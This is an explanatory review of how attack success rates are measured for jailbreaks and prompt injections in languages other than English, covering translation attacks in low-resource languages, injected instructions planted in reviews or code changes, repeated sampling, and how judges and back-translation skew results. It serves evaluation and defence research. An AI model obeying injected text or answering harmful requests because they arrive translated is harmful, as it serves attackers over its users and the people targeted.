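# Attack success rates of language models in languages other than English: harmful requests and prompt injection

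## Harmful requests, injected instructions and the languages of language models

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies use these models to build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude and, increasingly, agents that carry out tasks by calling tools such as e-mail, files or a browser. Some attackers ask these systems for content that the developer trained the model to withhold. Others plant instructions in a web page or document for a model to read. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of such attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. Researchers have measured it mostly in English. In 2023 several teams reported that translating a request into another language, such as Zulu, was enough to get an answer from models that refused the same request in English. Research on other languages has grown since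 then.

### Two attacks

In a harmful request, the person typing the prompt is the attacker, and the victim is usually someone outside the conversation. Suppose a man asks a chat assistant in Swahili for a forged doctor's note to get a week off work. The attack succeeds if the assistant writes the note, and the victim is his employer. If the assistant refuses, he may reword the request or put it inside a story until the assistant complies. The prompt that works is a jailbreak, meaning a prompt worded or arranged so that the model answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

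In the usual kind of prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user. For example, a traveller might ask an assistant, in English, to summarise the online reviews of a guesthouse in Porto. The owner has added a sentence in Portuguese to one of the reviews, telling any AI model that reads it to call the breakfast the best in the city. If the summary does so, the attack has succeeded. Praising a breakfast breaks no safety rule, so the harm is entirely that the model followed the owner's instruction instead of the traveller's.

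*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines prompt injection formally. An application joins an instruction *s* to some data *x* and sends both to the model *f*, which returns *f*(*s* + *x*), the answer to the "target task". The attacker cannot change *s* but can replace *x* with an altered version *x′*, so that *f*(*s* + *x′*) carries out a different, "injected" task. In the paper's running example, a hiring manager screens CVs with a language model. The applicant is the attacker, the CV is the data, and the manager gets the wrong answer. A tester can count successful attacks by checking which of the two tasks the application performed.

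That definition fits an indirect injection, where the instruction arrives in text the model reads while working. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) also describes direct injections, which the user types, as when a customer tries to use a translation service for some other purpose. The victim is then the operator, the company that runs the service. A direct injection can look much like a jailbreak, but Wallace and colleagues distinguish the two by what the attacker is trying to get round. A jailbreak targets the safety behaviour that training put into the model and need not contradict any instruction in the conversation, whereas an injection tries to override instructions the model should be following.

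For a harmful request, the language that matters most is the one the user writes in. An injection involves at least two choices of language, one for the user's task and one for the planted text, which are in different languages in the guesthouse case.

### How a model learns to refuse

After pre-training alone, a language model refuses very few requests. In pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus, which teaches it languages and facts, including dangerous ones. The model learns to refuse in a later stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on example requests paired with good answers, some of which are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then adjusts the language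 model until the second model scores its answers highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

Companies use different methods of safety training. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's "Constitutional AI" reduces reliance on human feedback by having the model criticise and revise its own answers against written principles during training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an approach that OpenAI used for GPT-5, which rewards the model for being as helpful as it safely can and penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity. A model trained this way may give a partial, harmless answer where an older one would have refused.

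Safety training reduces harmful answers more in some languages than in others. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) put translated harmful requests to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, before and after safety training. Before it, 77% of the answers that addressed the request were harmful in five languages with plenty of digital text, among them English and Chinese, and 80% were harmful in five languages with little, among them Hausa and Igbo. After Meta had trained the model with RLHF, the share fell to about a third in the first group but only to 57% in the second. Safety training therefore created most of the gap between the two groups.

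To reduce harmful responses in other languages, Shen and colleagues machine-translated an English collection of human preference judgments into all ten languages and trained a model on the combined data. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the share of harmful responses by about 20 percentage points in high-resource languages and by less than 10 in low-resource ones, where RLHF had almost no effect. They attribute the weaker results to pre-training, in which the model saw too little text in languages such as Igbo for later training in them to work well. This is plausible, but poor machine translation could also explain part of the gap.

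### Why most of the work is in English

Each of these methods needs people to write, compare or check answers, and English has by far the most material of this kind. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that researchers designed most safety methods for English, around large annotated datasets that most of the world's languages do not have. Safety research also concentrates on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers and found about ten times as much work on English as on Chinese, even though Chinese is widely spoken. It also examined 24 leading models with published reports. Twenty were widely multilingual, but developers reported safety training and adversarial testing in several languages for only five.

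*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers set up to share safety practice, says that safety training is rarely done in languages other than English and, where it is, covers only a few well-resourced languages. Most safety test sets cover 10 to 20 of the more than 7,000 spoken languages. The brief also notes that commercial products often run separate filters over prompts and answers, so when a product fails a test in Hausa, for example, the fault may lie in the model, the filters or both.

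### The instruction hierarchy

Refusal training does little against the guesthouse owner, who asks for nothing a model should refuse. The defence in that case is the instruction hierarchy, which ranks system instructions, written by whoever built the application, above the user's instructions, and the user's above any text that tools return. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it, arguing that models commonly gave a stranger's web page the same priority as the developer's instructions.

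Wallace and colleagues used two kinds of example to train the model to follow the hierarchy. In the first, lower-ranked instructions agree with higher-ranked ones, as when a user asks a sales assistant to speak Spanish. For these, they split a request into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. In the second, the instructions conflict, and they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it could not proceed. They treated every instruction in a web search result as conflicting, so a model that learned this behaviour would summarise the Porto reviews as though the owner's sentence were absent. The training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to attempts to extract its system instructions by 63%, and its resistance to jailbreaks by over 30%, although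 the training data contained no jailbreaks. The trained model also refused or ignored some harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, divides authority into finer levels. The highest level is root rules that nobody can override, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. Under this scheme, a harmful request fails because a user cannot override a root rule, and an indirect injection fails because text from a web page has no authority by default. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 has a comparable scheme, which distinguishes the company, the operators who build on its models, and the end users.

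These are statements of intent. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as partly a target and says the company's released models do not yet fully match it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can give a lower-ranked request too much weight internally even though developers train specifically against this.

### Which models, and which languages

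"Non-English language model" usually means a multilingual model, such as GPT or Claude, prompted in a language like Thai or Arabic. It can also mean a language-specialised model, which a developer trained or adapted mainly for one language or region, as with ALLaM for Arabic. For a multilingual model, the safety question is whether refusals learned largely in English carry over to other languages. A specialised model may have had safety training in its own language, which should help, but many developers continue training an existing model on new text, which can undo its earlier safety training. Lemofouet and colleagues cite an experiment by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning a safety-trained model on entirely harmless text in a new language weakened its safety behaviour.

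Languages differ enormously in how much data developers can get in them. The usual measure comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorted some 2,500 languages into six classes. The classes are based on how many labelled datasets (text or speech that people have annotated for some task) each language has in two large catalogues, and on how much unlabelled text it has, measured by its number of Wikipedia pages. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) restates the classes with the counts below.

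| Class | Joshi and colleagues' name | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Lao, Irish, Swahili |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew, Bengali |
| 4 | The Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean, Vietnamese |
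| 5 | The Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish, Japanese |

Joshi and colleagues describe classes 0 to 2 as having limited data or none, and these are what most people mean by low-resource languages. The label refers to data rather than population, so Amharic is in class 2 despite having 22 million speakers in their figures. Usage is less consistent for languages in the middle. Shen and colleagues count Urdu as low-resource, and other safety researchers count Bengali, though both are in class 3. Two studies can therefore report a "low-resource" average over quite different sets of languages.

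The classes also help in judging a developer's safety claims. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of the system card (the safety report) that Anthropic issued for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model gave harmless answers to 97.84% of plainly harmful requests, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The result is reassuring for those seven languages, but all belong to classes 4 and 5, so it is weak evidence about Zulu.

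### The puzzle

A model's poor grasp of a language can either raise or lower the success rate of attacks in that language. A model that knows little Igbo has probably learned less about refusing harmful requests in Igbo, which makes attacks more likely to succeed. But it may also fail to understand the request, or understand it and produce an answer too garbled to use. Theory alone does not settle which effect is larger.

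Shen and colleagues found both effects in GPT-4. In the high-resource languages they tested, at least 98% of answers addressed the request, and at most 2% of those were harmful. In Igbo, only 72% of answers addressed the request, but 38% of those were harmful, so about 27% of all Igbo prompts received harmful answers. Misunderstanding reduced the attack's success, but by much less than the loss of refusal increased it.

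Newer models misunderstand far less. On a broad knowledge test reported on Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5% of its English score in Yoruba, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0%. A knowledge test is an imperfect guide to whether a model can write usable instructions in Yoruba, but poor language skills can no longer offer much protection in the strongest models. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which examines models' internal representations, suggests that refusal may not have improved along with comprehension. In the languages studied, harmful prompts connect only weakly to the representation of harm that safety training built up in English, though the paper acknowledges that this evidence is correlational.

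In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 model configurations, each a model at one randomness setting. The GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the early studies would predict, but 22 of the 61 configurations were most vulnerable in English. Across the Grok models, attacks succeeded 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

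Zhang and colleagues checked whether incomprehension could explain the reversal in the Grok answers. Only 2.2% of the answers showed signs of it, and after they corrected for these, English was still 6 to 9 points above every low-resource language. The reversal is less widespread than the count of 22 out of 61 suggests, because 16 of the 22 are Grok configurations and the same model is counted again at each setting. However, some GPT configurations also showed it on a second test set. A language with less data can therefore test as safer than English even when the model understands the question.

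Injected instructions raise a similar problem. A model with poor Portuguese may ignore the guesthouse owner's sentence as noise, while a model with good Portuguese will understand it and must then decline to act on it. The Frontier Model Forum lists multilingual prompt injection among known failure patterns, on the grounds that English-centred screening misses it. This reason concerns filters and doesn't show whether the model behind the filter is more likely to obey an instruction in Portuguese than the same instruction in English.

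## How attack success rate is calculated

Whether a model looks easier to attack in Portuguese than in English depends partly on how the tester counts successful attacks. Two teams can give the same model the same prompts and correctly report attack success rates of 25% and 60%, because they define the rate differently.

### Goals, answers and attempts

A test starts from a list of *n* goals, each a thing the attacker wants, such as the forged doctor's note. For each goal the tester collects up to *K* answers from the model, perhaps by asking again, rewording the request or translating it. A judge *J*, which may be a person or a program, marks each answer as a success or a failure. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual rate in a form equivalent to this:

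ASR = (number of goals for which *J* marks at least one of up to *K* answers as a success) / *n*

Attack success rate here is the share of goals for which at least one attack succeeds, although the name suggests the share of attacks that succeed. If a tester tries ten goals ten times each, and five of the goals get one harmful answer each, the rate is 50% per goal and 5% per answer. The two rates are always equal only when each goal gets a single answer.

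More attempts raise the rate per goal even if the model's behavior doesn't change. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For *p* = 1%, this chance is about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 400.

The formula applies to one goal at a time, and using an average *p* across goals can give a misleading result. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 20% of requests on a single try. In the first, a fifth of the requests always work and the rest never do, so the rate stays at 20% however many times the attacker tries. In the second, every request has a 20% chance of working on each try, so at least one of ten tries succeeds for 89% of requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a similar effect in Llama 2 when they raised the temperature,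 the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The rate for single answers stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 answers climbed because many requests went from having almost no chance of success to having a small chance.

They also criticise a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% against Llama 2 and a rival scored 31%, because the first figure used the best of 392 answers per request and the second used a single answer. To test the effect of repetition alone, they put 160 unaltered requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at high temperature. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% that an earlier study, using a different judge, had reported for the best of 17 jailbreaks. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, avoids this confusion by reporting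 both the share of cases in which any attempt worked and the share in which the first attempt worked.

### What counts as success

Under the loosest definition, an attack succeeds if the model does not refuse. A program searches the answer for stock refusal phrases, such as "I can't help with that", and counts a success if it finds none. This takes little computation, but it also counts gibberish as a success.

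A stricter definition counts an attack as successful only if the answer contains harmful content. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put 315 requests to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in English and nine other languages. They classified each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or incoherent) and calculated the attack success rate as the percentage of all answers that were unsafe.

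The strictest common definition also asks whether the answer would help the attacker. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, have a language model read the request and the answer and produce three numbers. The refusal mark *r* is 1 if the answer is a refusal and 0 otherwise, while *s* and *c* rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the answer is. The score is

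(1 − *r*)(*s* + *c* − 2)/8

which runs from 0 to 1. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for being convincing scores 5/8, or 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant answer with the lowest rating on both scales. To get a success rate from these scores, a tester has to choose a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues count anything above 0.5. Some papers report the average score instead, which is a different quantity: two answers at 0.5 have the same average as one at 0 and one at 1, but only the second pair contains a success by that threshold.

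Souly and colleagues compared several judges' scores with human ratings of 1,361 answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Searching for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT score overstated it by 0.01. The phrase search overstated success so much partly because jailbreaks that get past a model's refusals also tend to make its answers worse. Judges' scores differ even more for translated attacks.

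Usefulness is a good test for instructions, since vague ones help nobody, but a poorer test for abuse. Nguyen and colleagues point out that harassment may do harm whether or not it is specific or convincing.

### What to do with unusable answers

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests in a language it handles poorly. The model refuses 40, gives incoherent or irrelevant answers to 35 and gives harmful answers to 25. The attack success rate is 60% if every answer that isn't a refusal counts as a success, and 25% if only harmful answers count. If the tester drops the 35 incoherent or irrelevant answers and divides the 25 harmful answers by the remaining 65 responses, the rate is 38.5%.

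In real data, the choice of calculation method can change which of two languages has the higher attack success rate. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful requests and had people sort GPT-4's answers into those that engaged with the request, those that refused and those that were unclear. Their success rate is the share of all requests that got an engaging answer. The last two columns below show their results recalculated by the other two methods.

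| Language | Refused | Unclear | Engaged | Rate if success is "not refused" | Rate if unclear answers are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 17.1% | 29.8% | 53.1% | 82.9% | 75.6% |
| Scots Gaelic | 45.2% | 11.7% | 43.1% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Hmong | 4.6% | 66.5% | 28.9% | 95.4% | 86.2% |
| Guaraní | 18.3% | 65.8% | 16.0% | 81.7% | 46.6% |

Hmong is a much less effective language for an attacker than Zulu by the paper's own count, but it is the most effective of the four by either of the other methods. The results differ because GPT-4 refused almost nothing in Hmong but often just named the language or translated the request into English.

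*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of prompt injections against agents, excludes unusable answers from the rate because a malformed output shows neither that the attack worked nor that the model resisted it. The resulting rate estimates how a model behaves when it understands its input, which helps predict how a more fluent successor would behave. But it overstates the present danger, because an attack that produces gibberish has failed. In Shen and colleagues' test of GPT-4 in Igbo, excluding such answers raises the rate by about 11 percentage points. If a paper reports the numbers of successful attacks, resisted attacks and unusable answers, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

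### Asking the same question a hundred times

In October 2026 Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment that used many attempts per request and several definitions of success. They took 50 harmful requests in English and sent each one unchanged 100 times to Llama 2, without a jailbreak and at the default temperature of the software that ran the model. A request counted as a success if the judge accepted at least one answer, though the classifier was given only the answer that a separate scoring model had picked.

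| Judge | One answer per request | 100 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase found | 0% | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 0% | 80% |
| Language model using the StrongREJECT instructions | 0% | 50% |

An informal check by hand put the true figure at about 42%. The model therefore had a real weakness that did not show in its perfect record on single answers, but the 100% figure greatly overstated it. Some of the answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent text containing a few words from the request.

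A judge's errors also accumulate over many attempts. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successful attacks, independently each time, it will count at least one of 100 harmless answers as a success for 63% of goals. A judge that is accurate enough for single answers may be too inaccurate to pick the best of 100. Nguyen and colleagues had not checked their StrongREJECT judge against independent human labels, and they tested one small model from 2023. The 50% figure is therefore weak evidence about current models, but it still gives a strong reason to compare any jailbreak with the plain request repeated the same number of times.

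### Injections and the no-attack baseline

An injection succeeds when the model carries out the injected task. Agents work in several steps, and testers differ on which step an attack must reach to count as a success. Zhan and colleagues count a data theft only if the agent both retrieves the data and sends them to the attacker. For one test of web-browsing agents, *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), which trains models to resist injections, reports both how often the injection diverted the agent at any point and how often the agent finished the attacker's task. *Render Before Reading* (2026) similarly distinguishes completing the attacker's goal with the right details from only attempting it.

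The looser count better measures whether a model obeys injected text, and the stricter count better measures how much damage follows. The two probably differ most in languages the model handles poorly, because it may obey the instruction but fail to carry out the task correctly. An attack can also fail without the model resisting it. About 30% of the attacks that Zhan and colleagues drafted with GPT-4 left out details the agent needed, such as which currency to sell Bitcoin for. They added the missing details, because an agent that stops to ask for a currency has not resisted the attack.

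Some injected tasks allow partial success. Liu and colleagues, whose definition of prompt injection appeared above, score how well the model performs the injected task. When the task was to summarise a text, GPT-4 scored only about 0.4 out of 1 under attack. That doesn't show that it resisted, because it also scored 0.41 when given the same task openly. The score measures overlap with a reference summary, and even good summaries differ in wording. They therefore added a "matching rate", which compares the answer under attack with the same model's answer to an open request. For summaries it was about 0.8. The same comparison would be just as useful in a language that the model writes badly, where a low score could reflect poor writing rather than resistance.

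Injection tests also need a baseline without any attack, because the outcome that an injection aims at may happen anyway, whereas a chat assistant does not write a forged doctor's note unless somebody asks for one. For example, an injection might tell a model to call a hotel's breakfast the best in Porto, but an honest summary might say the same if most guests loved it. In one test from Liu, Jia and colleagues' *LongPIBench* (2026), GPT-4o reviews a code change while an attacker tries to get it approved. GPT-4o approved 27% of the changes both with no injection and with the simplest injection, so that injection did not raise the approval rate, even though its measured success rate was 27%. When the injected text posed as a message from someone in authority, approvals rose to 89%, which is 62 percentage points above the baseline.

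Another solution is to remove the ambiguous cases beforehand. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for building injection tests, discards any attack whose success condition is already met when the agent runs without the injection. Whichever method a tester uses, the baseline has to be in the same language as the attack, because a model might approve more job applications in Portuguese than in English even without an injection.

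A low rate can also mean that the agent is bad at its tasks, since an agent that fails to open a web page will never read the instruction hidden there. For this reason *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used benchmark, reports the attack success rate together with the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack and the share it completes correctly under attack. On one set of tasks, Wang and colleagues found that a defence called CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 44.4% to zero, but the agent's score on its ordinary tasks also fell from 82.2% to zero.

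### How precise a rate is

A rate of 25 out of 100 is an estimate, and another 100 prompts of the same kind would give a somewhat different one. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For small sets of yes-or-no results, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval. For a measured rate *q* from *n* prompts, with *z* = 1.96, it runs between the two values of

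[*q* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 25 successes in 100 prompts this gives 17.5% to 34.3%. With 100 successes in 400, the interval narrows to between 21.0% and 29.5%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains that the standard confidence interval, which relies on the normal distribution, works badly on small samples. The problem is worst when no attack succeeds, because the interval then has zero width and makes the model look perfectly safe. The Wilson interval still has width in this case. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a study of combined defences against injection, notes that zero successes in 40 runs are still compatible with a true rate of up to 8.8%.

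These confidence intervals account only for chance in which prompts were sampled, and they assume that the prompts are independent. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the English set behind many multilingual tests, ask for instructions for making a bomb. Near-duplicate prompts add less information than independent ones, so a set with many of them has more uncertainty than the formula gives. Errors in translation or judging add further uncertainty.

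### Comparing one language with another

The simplest comparison subtracts the English success rate from the rate in another language. Suppose that 15 of 100 requests succeed in English and 25 of 100 succeed in Swahili. If the tester used different requests in each language, the 95% confidence interval for the ten-point difference runs from about −1 to 21 points, so chance could explain it. If the tester used the same 100 requests in both, only the requests with different outcomes in the two languages are evidence of which language is riskier. If 12 requests succeeded only in Swahili and 2 only in English, the interval is about 3 to 17 points, and chance is no longer a good explanation. Comparing the same requests requires translations that preserve each request's meaning and a record of every result, which Nguyen and colleagues urge researchers to keep.

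The ratio between two attack success rates can be more dramatic than the difference between them, but less reliable. In Deng and colleagues' test, 0.63% of ChatGPT's answers were unsafe in English, compared with an average of 10.19% in the nine other languages, about sixteen times the English rate. But the English rate is based on only two unsafe answers to 315 requests. Its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.3%, so the true ratio could be under five or over fifty. The difference of nearly ten percentage points is much more reliable.

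An average over languages also hides the variation between them. ChatGPT's rate in Bengali was 28.25%, nearly three times the average, so the average is of little use to a Bengali speaker. Reporting the rate for the worst language avoids this problem, but that rate is usually too high because it is the highest of several noisy measurements. If a model had a true rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and a tester tried 100 prompts in each, the highest measured rate would typically be around 15%. A tester can correct for this by testing the worst language again on new prompts.

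The any-language rate is the share of requests that succeed in at least one of the languages tried. It applies to an attacker with access to a translation website, who can try one language after another and needs only one to work. The rate depends on how much the successful requests overlap between languages. Suppose a model has an attack success rate of 10% in each of four languages. If the same requests succeed in all four, the any-language rate is 10%. If no request succeeds in more than one, it is 40%. If success in one language is independent of success in the others, it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34.4%.

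Deng and colleagues found that 44.76% of requests succeeded in at least one language against ChatGPT and 27.30% against GPT-4, while the average success rates per language were 10.19% and 5.96%. If success in one language were independent of success in the others, the combined rates would have been at least 62% and 42%, so the same requests often succeeded in several languages. Successful requests overlapped less across the four languages in the table above. Yong and colleagues reached a rate of 79.04% by combining those languages, close to the 84% expected if successes were independent.

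An any-language rate is a best-of-*K* rate with languages in place of repeated tries. As with repeated tries, adding a language can raise the rate but never lower it, so a rate for nine languages is not comparable with one for four. It is also unfair to compare nine languages with a single attempt in English. The proper control is to make the same request nine times in English, at a temperature that lets the answers vary. Without this control, some of the apparent effect of language may come from the extra attempts.

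### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. They point out that nobody would judge a new drug by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate. Comparing the best of 392 answers with a single answer is the same kind of mistake.

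The other condition is measurement validity, meaning that each rate accurately measures what it is supposed to measure. A rate can fail this condition because of the prompts used. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an English test set in which ten prompts were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They concluded that answering would clearly break the rules for only one prompt, and that seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence about a model's safety.

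The judge can violate it too, even with good prompts. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The rate the tester can expect to measure is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet the measured rates are 46% and 60% if the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly accepts 16% of failures for the first model, but 90% and 30% for the second. The same arithmetic applies to one model tested in two languages. A judge that is equally accurate overall in English and Swahili, but more lenient in Swahili, will make Swahili look more dangerous when it is not. A tester who has people label a sample of answers in each language can solve the formula for α and remove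 the error.

Using the same judge and procedure for every language does not guarantee a fair comparison, and Chouldechova and colleagues argue that it isn't necessary. In their example, a tester measuring toxic speech in Canada needs one definition for both English and French, but different procedures for applying it in each language.

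## How answers in other languages are judged

A test of 500 requests in ten languages produces 5,000 answers, and few research teams include readers of Igbo, Telugu and Korean. Most teams therefore judge the answers automatically, using a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or a language model with written instructions. Some also hire native speakers, at least to check a sample. Each of these four methods produces different errors in languages other than English.

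### Word lists and classifiers

Testers can check an answer against a list of stock refusal phrases and count the attack as successful if none appears. The usual lists are in English, so a polite refusal in Korean counts as a successful attack unless the tester translates the list or the answer. Translating the list is difficult because speakers of some languages avoid refusing outright. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) noted this for refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi. A list containing the Korean for "I can't help with that" would miss an answer that refuses by steering the user towards something legal.

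A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to give each answer a score or a label. Nguyen and colleagues used one trained on pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. It gives each answer a risk score, and they counted any score above 0.5 as a successful attack. A classifier works best on text that resembles its training examples, so one trained mostly on English may be little more accurate than chance in Hausa. Unfamiliar styles can mislead it even in English. When Nguyen and colleagues tested a jailbreak that sets the request inside a science-fiction story, the classifier found no successes in 150 cases, while a language model acting as judge found 56.

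### Language models with a rubric

To use a language model as a judge, the tester gives it the request, the answer and a rubric (written criteria for the verdict). The model returns a label or a score, often with a reason. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of seven African languages, used GPT-4.1 to label answers "jailbroken", "refused" or "deflected", where "deflected" means that the answer misses the point of the request without refusing it. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that mix English, Chinese and Spanish. It also gave the judge the original English request, so the judge did not have to work out the meaning from a partly translated prompt.

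Even a judge that is proficient in the language may apply the rubric differently across languages. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) machine-translated English answers into five languages and had six models judge every version. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the Hindi version unsafe because it lacked warnings, but marked the English original, which also lacked them, safe. Judges also tend to be too lenient when an answer opens with a warning and then gives the harmful content. This was the most common cause of disagreement with people in the joint test.

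The measured success rate also depends on which model judges the answers. In a pilot, Zhou and colleagues had two models judge the same Gemini answers with the same rubric. One marked 6.4% of the answers as giving useful harmful content, and the other marked 17.4%. The second judge marked nearly every answer the first had marked and many more, which suggests that it required less detail before calling an answer harmful.

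### Native speakers

Native speakers judge the same material as a language model and usually use the same rubric. Researchers check the other judges against native speakers' verdicts, though people disagree too, especially about borderline answers. In Zhou and colleagues' study, two annotators agreed about harm on 182 of the 183 answers for which both gave a firm verdict. *BabelSafe* (2026) had ten people label each item in 13 language settings, and its answers were deliberately close to the line between safe and unsafe. Individual annotators matched the benchmark's own label for those answers only 72.6% of the time, though some of the mismatches may be mistakes by the language model that produced the labels.

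Human judging can be inexpensive, although cost is the usual reason for not relying on it. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label each of 1,500 answers and paid each speaker $0.20 per answer, for a total of about $900. Finding qualified speakers who are willing to read harmful text is probably a bigger obstacle than cost.

### Translating answers back into English

Many testers use software to translate the answer into English before judging it. This step, called back-translation, lets them use English-language judges. An English word list can then detect a refusal written in Zulu, a classifier trained on English can assess the answer, and a researcher who reads no Zulu can check the verdicts.

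Back-translation can also hide harm. If the software turns a correct instruction in Hmong into nonsense, the judge will see a useless answer. It may also translate a slur as a neutral word, which matters for harassment because the harm is in the wording.

Machine translation can make a harmless answer look harmful. If the software drops a "not", a warning becomes advice. Translation can also make broken text look coherent. The joint test's report includes a Telugu answer described there as incomprehensible, but the English translation is a mostly readable biography of a film star. A judge who saw only the English would conclude that the model had written a proper answer.

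A language model used as the translator may refuse to translate harmful text. Akinode and colleagues avoided commercial language models when translating prompts into Yorùbá because those models often refused sensitive text. If the translator refused to translate a harmful answer, a check that matches a list of refusal phrases would count that refusal as the tested model's.

There is little direct evidence on how much back-translation changes results. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) had GPT-5-mini choose the more helpful of two answers, one from a safety-trained model and one from a copy whose refusal behaviour had been removed. With back-translated text, the average result shifted by close to zero, and by 0.07 at most. Scores for individual items correlated at about 0.8, so some verdicts changed. This is reassuring for the languages they tested, such as Korean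 and Thai, but the judge rated helpfulness rather than harm, and translation software handles Korean much better than Hmong. A tester working in Hmong could judge both the original and the translation, and send answers with conflicting verdicts to a native speaker.

### One attack, three success rates

Nguyen and colleagues' October 2026 study shows how much the choice of judge can change a result. They translated 50 harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guaraní, sent them to three small open models (Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3), and translated the answers back into English. A request counted as successful against a model if it worked in any of the four languages. The table shows how many of the 50 requests succeeded against each model.

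| Judge | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal word list | 46 | 50 | 48 | 144 of 150 (96.0%) |
| Trained classifier | 25 | 40 | 29 | 94 of 150 (62.7%) |
| Language model with StrongREJECT instructions | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 of 150 (2.7%) |

One study tested eight kinds of jailbreak. Translation had the highest success rate when a word list or a classifier judged the answers, but the lowest when a language model judged them. By the language model's judgments, translation succeeded less often than plain English requests sent once each with no jailbreak. Those plain requests succeeded 12 times out of 150, all with Vicuna.

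To see why, they read the 50 final answers from Vicuna, one per request, which a scoring model had picked from the four languages. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. Asked for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer, for example, it returned a sentence describing such a letter. The likely explanation is that Vicuna took translation to be the task. (An answer that merely repeated the request in Zulu would look the same after back-translation.)

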